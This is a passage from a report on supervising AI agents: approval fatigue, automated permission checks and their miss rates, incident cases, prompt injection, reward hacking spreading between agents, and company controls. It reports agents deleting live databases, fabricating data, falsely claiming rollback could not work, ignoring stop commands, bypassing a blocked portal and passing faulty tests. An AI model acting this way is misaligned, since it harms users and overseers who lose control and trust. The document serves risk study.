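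This is a sensible way to use limited attention, like the firm's choice to review only its 100 consequential actions, but it works only if dangerous actions look dangerous. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of agent failure. Participants generally thought the more severe kinds were harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and the ratings measure their opinions, not what they actually detect. Still, the results suggest that users already suspect they are focusing on the wrong things.

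Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may not be as careful when approving the agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others, 67 percent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that finished code is easier to check because developers can study it and come back to it, whereas at an approval prompt they have to predict what an action will do while in the middle of other work.

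Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Seventy percent of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how much they approved. All of this is self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without much thought can be reasonable. The more worrying result for control is that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive.

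### Supervising several agents at once

Even one agent writes faster than a person can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents, against about 5.3 for an average adult reader. To read everything three agents write, a developer would need to read roughly 20 to 25 times faster than normal.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft, eight of whom usually ran three agents at once. They started extra agents to fill the time spent waiting for the first. They then didn't notice when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, forgot which window belonged to which task, and struggled to resume their work after an interruption.

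The researchers built a tool for supervising several agents, with a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard that shows which agent needs attention. In a trial with 16 developers, people completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate with the tool and supervised one more agent at peak, on average. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The tool showed them where to look, but they still had to understand what they found. The tasks were short, so the trial can't show how people would cope over a full working day.

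Many developers find that agents save them work but also tire them out. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 percent said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63 percent rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The hardest were understanding code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files and agents, and not knowing whether the output was right. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Researchers call this overload "AI brain fry", according to the Irish Times.

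### Ways to keep reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for the developers who build agents and some for the organisations that use them.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records their own decision before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
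| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The organisation drops output targets that discourage careful checking |

Anthropic essentially planted errors for its testers, and a firm could do the same to measure its own *r*. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against the reviewers. Friction also takes time and irritates people, but it can be worth it. For the payments with an expected harm of €5.04, suppose that a slower procedure raises the cost of a review from €1 to €2 and the share of errors caught from 13.6 to 60 percent. Each review would then gain the firm about €1.02 instead of losing it €0.31.

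The paper considers the objection that better displays and explanations would solve the problem on their own. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough, because people rarely study explanations closely and may trust an agent more simply because it provides them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports their doubt. Its participants missed small but consequential errors in an agent's work. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

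Another objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. The difference is real but does not rule out adaptation, and the improvement reported in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that some adaptation is possible.

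### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

Anthropic has taken most of these decisions away from people. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In the original design, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some routine actions go ahead without a check. For the rest, a second Claude model reads the user's messages and the requested action, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders those. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.

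Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions and don't measure how common such harm is overall.

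Among business customers that had adopted auto mode, developers who used it shipped about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Productive developers may have been quicker to turn it on, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. Some increase is still plausible, because the agent no longer stops to wait for an answer.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode's check is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it still let 11 percent of the planted commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic had earlier written that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

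Catalini and colleagues worry about checkers that resemble the agent, and that concern also applies here because one Claude model checks another. The planted commands cannot show whether the two models share blind spots, because no agent chose them. A better test used 52 real cases in which Claude, acting as the agent, had gone further than the user wanted, and an early version of the check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An agent that reads too much into a vague instruction could easily make the same mistake.

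The check did far worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who gave Claude Code tasks with deliberately vague limits. It missed 81 percent of the unsafe actions. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the check. It still missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe actions it did evaluate, and it blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. These results fit the worry about shared blind spots, but vague instructions are hard for any reviewer, including a human. Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

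People also tend to miss the commands that an automated check misses, so a person clicking through prompts is a weak backup for one. In Anthropic's test, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, a lower rate than for the commands it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The effect of an automated check also depends on whether the check or the user makes the final decision. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven overreaching ones to the user, but participants blocked only 53.9 percent of them. Similarly, in the study of inserted code that Long and colleagues cite, 56 percent of developers accepted harmful code even after a warning. A check that only warns users still relies on the attention that repeated approval prompts have reduced.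 Blocking actions automatically avoids this problem, but false alarms then hold up legitimate work.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This fits its data if such reviews are rare enough to get real attention, although the 17 percent caught early in a session suggests that fewer prompts alone will not be enough. Willison would rather not depend on either kind of approval, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

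## How access to many applications turns small errors into large losses

When a mistake gets past both the reviewer and the automated check, the damage depends on what the agent can access. If an agent that can only read a stock list misreads it, the worst it can do is misreport the stock, but an agent that can also order, pay and delete can turn the same error into a large loss.

### A purchase that nobody approved

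Suppose a firm asks a procurement agent to keep the warehouse stocked with paper. The agent can read the stock file, agree terms with suppliers by email, place orders of up to €5,000 without a manager's approval, and pay any invoice that matches an order. The stock file lists 12 pallets, each holding 40 cartons, as "12" with no unit, and the agent reads this as 12 cartons.

1. The agent sets out to restore the usual stock of 480 cartons. It works out that it needs 468, which cost €19,656 at €42 each.
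2. The order system refuses an order that large, so the agent places four orders of 117 cartons, at €4,914 each.
3. The supplier offers 5 percent off for payment in advance with no returns, and the agent accepts.
4. Each of the four invoices matches its order, less the discount, and the agent pays €18,673 in total.

The firm permitted each of these steps, and it wanted the agent to place small orders, get discounts and pay promptly. But nobody approved spending €18,673 on paper the firm already had. A clerk who split an order to stay under the limit would have known they were avoiding a manager's approval, and one who had seen the full shelves would not have ordered.

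### Four ways the loss grows

The agent's permissions were wider than its task. Restocking an office's paper for a month takes one small order, but the login allowed any number of orders under €5,000 each. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), jointly written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives similar examples, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings. In the paper's procurement scenario, the organisation grants broad access to avoid friction and evaluates the permissions only once, when it deploys the agent.

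The error also passed from one application to the next. The misread stock figure led to four orders, the orders led to four payments, and the payments lowered the cash balance that the finance department uses for planning. Each application accepts the new entry because it comes from the firm's own account and is consistent with the entry before it. Whoever finds the mistake has to correct it in every application. This is one source of the spread that *b* stood for in the cost formula.

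An email might have cancelled the orders, but accepting the no-returns offer then made the purchase impossible to undo. An outsider may also lose something they cannot get back. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

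Agents also work faster than people notice mistakes. If the procurement agent had misread the units for every item in the file and placed six orders an hour from 6 p.m. until the clerk arrived at 8 a.m., it would have placed 84 orders worth up to €420,000 in total, with each order within the €5,000 limit. Even a user who is watching may be too slow. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted about 466 files a second. A user who noticed immediately and took ten seconds to stop it would still have lost more than 4,600 files.

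### Replit's deletion of live data, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent in a 12-day experiment. He had told the agent not to change any code, but it still had access to the live database. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent deleted the database and made up data to hide the error.

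The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work. Someone who believed the agent might have rebuilt the database by hand, so the false statement could have done more harm than the deletion.

Lemkin wrote that Replit "went rogue". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible", which places the fault in the product's design. Fortune (2025) reported that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. NDTV reported that Masad also offered a refund and promised an investigation.

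### Amazon's 13-hour outage, December 2025

Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon later said that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

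Amazon calls the interruption brief. It affected one service, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. The company afterward made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon attributes the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a coincidence. The Financial Times also described a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says that incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and it calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

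The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The excess permissions made the outage possible, and a person with the same access could have caused it. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose the deletion that stopped the service, so "coincidence" is a poor description of the agent's role.

### Advice from an agent at Meta, March 2026

A software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent could also post there, and it published an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. An employee followed the flawed advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that this exposed large amounts of company and user data for more than two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it.

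Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Closing the access ended the exposure but could not undo anything people had already seen. Meta said no user data was mishandled.

Meta said that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks would have avoided the problem. A human colleague could have given equally bad advice, but the engineer had no chance to read the agent's answer before it went out. The case also shows a limit of restricting an agent's own access to data, because a person with the necessary permissions made the harmful change.

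### OpenClaw and the inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but the connection still allowed it to delete messages without confirmation. It started deleting them and continued despite repeated commands to stop, so Yue had to shut it down on the computer where it was running.

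*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports a loss of more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. It is unclear whether Yue got any of them back.

Yue blamed context compaction, in which the harness compresses the earlier part of a long session because the model can work from only a limited amount of text. Her inbox was large, and the instruction to ask first was apparently lost in the compression. The cause is not fully known. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but she told other users that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

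Yue and Lemkin had each given a clear instruction, but their agents still had the access needed to violate it. In RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the company Git in Sky, makes the general point that a ban stated only in the conversation with the model places no technical limit on the agent.

### Larger incidents in the second half of 2026

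In September 2026, the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. When the agent was blocked from some information on the portal, it bypassed the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote other files to an internal server. Australia and OpenAI both say they found no sign that it had accessed patient records.

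OpenAI discovered the June 18 breach 54 days after it happened, and the government heard about it 30 days after that, by the dates in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government's own systems also missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company apologised for the delay and has since blocked live internet access in such research environments. Because this was a developer's test, it is weak evidence of how often office agents do such things, but it harmed an outsider.

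The harm from deleted files depends partly on whether they can be recovered. The Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* lost its finished season weeks before the premiere, reportedly after the production company gave an AI agent access to its server. The backup also failed. The raw footage survived, but the team has to edit the whole season again and the show will not air until 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster's investigation blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

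The law professor William Baude asked Claude to update page numbers and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A backup helps only if the agent cannot delete it too. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database and its backups within seconds, according to RIAMO.

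The largest loss came on October 29, 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had infected one employee's computer through a fake job interview, then used the company's internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). One of those devices had permission to install software, and the hackers used that permission to reach the systems that authorise transfers. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* reports that about 233 million units of the currency XRP left Binance in four minutes. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the total. The hackers might have found another way in, but the AI tool's access to colleagues' devices meant they didn't need one.

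### Why outside content can misdirect an agent

Binance's attackers needed control of an employee's computer, but an outsider can sometimes influence an agent just by writing something it will read, which security specialists call prompt injection. An email or web page that a tool returns ends up in the same text as the user's instructions. Developers mark the different parts and train models to put the user's instructions first, but the model still determines which sentences to follow, and it can get this wrong. The catalogue page in the earlier purchasing example could make an agent disregard a rival's quotes in this way.

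In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an attacker who has no permissions in the firm's systems can compromise a minor tool and use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted account's normal work, which delays detection.

The possible harm depends on the combination of what an agent reads and what it can do. If an agent reads three sources of outside text and has five tools that change something, there are 15 possible routes from a stranger's sentence to an action, and a fourth source adds five more. The count doesn't measure how likely an attack is, but it shows why a harmless-looking connection can increase the risk from tools the firm approved long ago. Text that isn't malicious, such as an outdated price list on a supplier's website, can also mislead the agent.

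### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams also read one another's output and can pick up bad behavior from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Passing the faulty test counted as cheating, a form of reward hacking.

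Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents in teams could open a shared record that contained their teammates' code and usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
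| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat after review by an AI, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

The 33 percent in the second row came mostly from the sentence about acceptance. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, whereas only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Acceptance also mattered when agents saw identical cheats. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled and 82 percent if it was labeled "accepted".

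Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

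An agent may take a teammate's cheat as permission, but the cheat also gives it working code for a test that no honest solution can pass. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and the fact that agents also copied rejected cheats supports the second. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

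All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the percentages do not carry over to an office, though the mechanism might. In the paper-buying example, the order history shows four orders just under the limit, all accepted. Another agent that checks this history before a large purchase could learn that splitting orders works and that the firm seems to allow it.

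### Why incidents give no rate of harm

Incident reports can show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes how, but not how often, because hardly anyone reports the runs in which an agent did its job. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells AI security products, draws on 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies, and 137 cases involved real damage, 65 of them through deleted data, according to RIAMO. Those 137 cases would mean that about one run in 7,300 caused damage if they came from a million runs, or about one in 7.3 million if they came from a billion.

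Cyera also estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. That estimate depends on reviewers rejecting those actions, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands they saw.

A large count of incidents can mislead. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* explains that AI companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, many designed to provoke bad behaviour, and that most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the tests.

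Anthropic has published one of the few incident counts with a known total. It searched 141,000 transcripts of evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had got into outside systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. The search relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Even a count with a known total therefore depends on how thorough the search was, and a rate for evaluations does not apply to agents that handle invoices.

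Public records also contain mistakes. The OECD's AI-written entry on Replit describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. Headlines attribute the Swedish season to an AI agent, but the broadcaster denies this. Other incidents never become public, because a firm that restores its files overnight has little reason to announce the loss.

A comparison would also need the human error rate for the same work, since people delete databases too. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but without error counts for both, that does not show whether the tools make more mistakes than people. Error counts would not be enough either, because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a clerk makes 20 mistakes in 100,000 actions, at an average cost of €500. An agent makes 10 in the same number of actions, at an average cost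 of €5,000, because each one spreads through several applications before anyone notices. The agent's mistakes then cost €0.50 per action, compared with €0.10 for the clerk's.

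## How company risk controls are being rebuilt for agents

Firms had ways to limit expensive mistakes long before they used agents. A clerk's login opens only the programs the job requires, a manager approves large orders, an auditor checks a sample of the accounts, and the IT department tests new software before anyone uses it. These controls rely on assumptions about employees and ordinary software that don't hold when an agent does the work.

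### What existing controls assume

Login systems are designed for named employees with fixed roles. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that current systems typically recognise one individual and grant permissions set in advance. But an agent may act for several people with different permissions, or start other agents to do part of a job. Some firms work around this by letting the agent use an employee's login. Fisher (2026) objects to this practice in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026) explains that the practice makes it hard to tell who carried out an action.

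Accounting departments also separate duties, so that one person prepares a payment and another approves it. A mistake then has to get past two people, and theft usually requires both to collude. In the paper-buying example, the agent paid each invoice because it matched an order. Matching is a useful check when somebody else placed the order, but the same agent had placed it, so the match added no independent evidence. Having a second agent approve payments restores the separation only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

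Periodic reviews rely on changes coming slowly enough to inspect. A monthly review finds a new kind of mistake after about ten working days on average. By then, a clerk making 40 ledger entries a day has made 400, while an agent making 1,000 a day has made 10,000.

Testing software once before use makes sense if the same input always produces the same output until somebody changes the code. An agent may treat two identical invoices differently, and its behaviour may change when the developer updates its model. IMDA therefore recommends repeating tests with small variations and monitoring agents after launch. Banks have a similar problem when they validate the models they rely on, a process called model risk management. IBM's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls for real-time monitoring and for changes to the "three lines of defence", in which business units manage their own risks, a risk department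 challenges them and internal auditors check both. One-off tests are a real weakness, though IBM has an interest in this conclusion because it sells software for governing AI.

### Identities, permissions and caps

The simplest replacement for a borrowed login is a separate identity for each agent. IMDA recommends tying each identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, recording whom the agent acts for, and keeping all agent identities in a central register. The firm can then trace an action to someone who can explain it, and shut off one agent without locking out an employee. Once set up, separate identities slow work down very little.

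Companies can then set permissions by task instead of by job title. An agent gets only the access it needs, for as long as it needs it, and IMDA adds that nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This limits the damage from mistakes and manipulation. But if a task unexpectedly requires more access, the agent has to wait for someone to grant it.

IMDA prefers to build such limits into the software, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt. For the same reason, spending and volume caps work best when the system that receives the request enforces them. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the director's limits and blocks anything outside them. The hardware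 also holds the salaries and bank details, which the agent never sees.

A limit on the total would not catch an overpayment to one employee that is offset by an underpayment to another. Limits also have to apply to the right quantity. The limit of €5,000 per order did not stop the procurement agent from placing four smaller orders, but a weekly limit per supplier would have. Tighter limits delay legitimate work more often.

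### Approval, trial runs and undo

Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, decided in advance which actions by its IT support agent need approval. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
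| 30% | Failed connections between programs | The agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | People only |

This saves engineers' attention for the requests where it matters most, and only those requests have to wait. But Dayos treats the whole first group as fully reversible, when only the settings themselves can be restored. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor reads before the next audit.

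Another option is to approve a plan before the agent starts. @IT reports that NIST describes a "flight plan" that sets out the permitted actions in advance. The user waits once, at the beginning, and judges the purpose of the work as well as its steps. This fits the finding that Claude Code users reject far more plans than single actions. But the user approves the plan before the agent has seen everything it will find, so the agent must stop when the work no longer fits the plan. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when no reviewer is available, so an agent working overnight may lose hours.

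Trial runs let a firm see what an agent would do before it can do any harm. The agent can work on a copy of the system, or propose actions while employees still carry them out. During the trial the firm saves little or no time, and a copy never behaves exactly like the real system.

If an agent's action can be undone, the firm can correct a mistake afterwards. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends stricter approval, a simulation or carrying out the action in stages when the firm can't guarantee that it can be undone. A delay can also make an action reversible. If a mail program holds an agent's emails for 30 minutes, an employee can cancel them during that time. This takes no staff time unless something goes wrong, but every email arrives 30 minutes later.

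### What the log has to record

An activity log lets the firm reconstruct what happened. The *Infosecurity Magazine* article recommends recording which agent acted, who or what started the task, what authority the agent used, which tools and data it accessed, and what changed as a result. The agent must not be able to alter these records. The agent's own account of its reasoning is less useful because, IMDA warns, it may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

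Logging barely slows an agent down, but it prevents nothing unless a person or an automated system checks the log in time. IMDA suggests automatic alerts for events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject actions and how quickly they decide. As with the approval rate for Claude Code, a low rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, so a firm would also have to check some of the approved actions.

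### A refund agent with a full set of limits

Suppose an online shop receives 200 refund requests a day. About 170 are for less than €50, with an average of €20. Another 25 are for €50 to €200, and five are for more. The shop gives the work to an agent with these limits:

| Control | Setting | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account, and the head of customer service is responsible for it | None |
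| Permissions | It can read the order in question and refund up to the price paid, only to the original card | Unusual cases wait for an employee |
| Caps in the payment system | €50 per order and €5,000 a day without approval | Refunds stop when the agent reaches a cap |
| Approval | An employee decides requests from €50 to €200 and handles larger ones personally | 30 customers a day wait for a person |
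| Undo | The payment system holds all refunds until 6 p.m. | Up to a day for each customer |
| Log | The payment system records every payment and refused attempt, and alerts the head of customer service to unusual patterns | None |

A customer asks for an €18 refund for a broken mug. The agent checks the order and approves the refund, which goes out without human review.

Another customer reports that a €120 jacket never arrived. The agent finds the courier's delivery record and passes the case to an employee, who decides whom to believe. The agent can't avoid this review by splitting the refund into three payments of €40, because the cap applies to the whole order.

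A third message contains a hidden instruction to send the refund to a different card. The agent may follow it, but the payment system blocks the payment and the attempt appears in the log.

The daily cap matters most when many small refunds go wrong together. Suppose word spreads that the agent refunds anyone who reports a missing parcel, and 1,000 people falsely claim €40 each in one day. Each refund is within the agent's permissions, so without the daily cap the shop could lose €40,000. With the cap, it would lose at most €5,000, and less if an employee sees the alert and cancels refunds before 6 p.m. Honest customers who write after the agent reaches the cap have to wait.

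If each request takes an employee three minutes, the staff now spend 90 minutes a day on 30 requests instead of ten hours on 200. With the limits in place, the shop therefore saves 85 percent of the time it could have saved by removing people entirely.

The shop could then give the agent more autonomy as the agent builds up a good record. Suppose the shop wants to be 95 percent confident that the agent gets fewer than one refund in 1,000 wrong. If mistakes are independent, it needs about 3,000 checked decisions in a row without a mistake, because an agent that gets one in 1,000 wrong would have only a 5 percent chance of such a run (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This takes about 18 days for refunds under €50 but 600 days for refunds above €200, by which time the shop will probably have changed the model and need to start again. A good record can therefore justify more autonomy for frequent small actions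 much sooner than for rare large ones, where the shop has to rely on caps and people.

### Delegation as a transfer of authority

The refund limits depend on the size of the payment, but size is only one reason to keep control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a broader framework. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions that assigns a task together with authority, responsibility and accountability. Such delegation also requires clear roles, boundaries and purpose, and a way to establish trust.

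The framework lists 11 characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. One is reversibility, which separates drafting an email from sending it. Another is verifiability. Work that is hard to check, such as open-ended research, needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. The framework also allows for leaving work to people, because closely monitoring an agent on high-stakes tasks can make it cost more than a person.

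Tomašev and colleagues also take ideas from research on human organisations. "Span of control" is the number of workers one manager can supervise well, and they argue that firms need to find the equivalent for agents. The "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that a worker follows without question. When a task passes along a chain of agents, each may follow a slightly misunderstood request because nothing in it is forbidden. The researchers want agents to question such requests or ask a person. This would catch some errors that fixed permissions miss, but it relies on the agent's judgement, so it can't replace a cap in the payment system.

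The researchers conclude that oversight should vary with the task. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion from a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, based on a survey of more than 2,000 people. More than a third of the companies surveyed were already using agents, and another 44 percent planned to. According to the report, too much supervision cancels the benefit of an agent, while too little exposes the firm to risk. It recommends adjusting oversight to context and performance, and managing agents more like coworkers than like traditional tools. The summary doesn't specify how much supervision is too much, which a manager would need to know.

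### Setting limits before the agent starts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing agents to coworkers has its limits. A new employee learns unwritten priorities from training and colleagues, and a manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. An agent has no such background, and a conversation may not change how it behaves. Its user therefore has to write down the priorities that an employee would pick up.

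Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's work email, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she loses the time the agent was supposed to save. If she only looks for patterns afterwards, a confidential result may already have reached a journalist. They call both methods reactive and argue that she also needs to exercise control before the agent starts.

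The person directing the agent writes a "normative agenda", which contains rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must come back to her. She might prohibit it from sharing unpublished results and require it to refer all journalists to her. After the agent has worked within the agenda, she inspects its log and the reasons it gave, and revises the agenda for the next round.

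The values are there because rules about single actions may not capture the purpose of those actions. Baum and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but gets its passenger home quickly when the passenger wanted to get home safely. Likewise, a refund agent could apply every rule correctly and still lose the shop's most loyal customers.

The paper names four places where this can fail. With the refund agent, the shop may forget a rule (specification) or enter €500 in the payment system instead of €50 (translation). The agent may break a rule (compliance), or nobody may notice the problem in the log (inspection). A different person could be responsible in each case, so the distinction helps a firm decide what to fix.

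Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda can create an illusion of control. A long list of rules may reassure a manager who never reads the log. An agenda also doesn't remove the weaknesses of human approval, because a person still has to judge the cases the agent refers.

### Official guidance and its legal force

Most official guidance on agents is voluntary, and Singapore's is the most detailed. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026) describes the first version, from January 2026, as a best-practice guide. IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. That version covers an agent's whole life, from choosing suitable tasks to training users. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one "all-powerful" agent, and warns against using OpenClaw unmodified for financial transactions.

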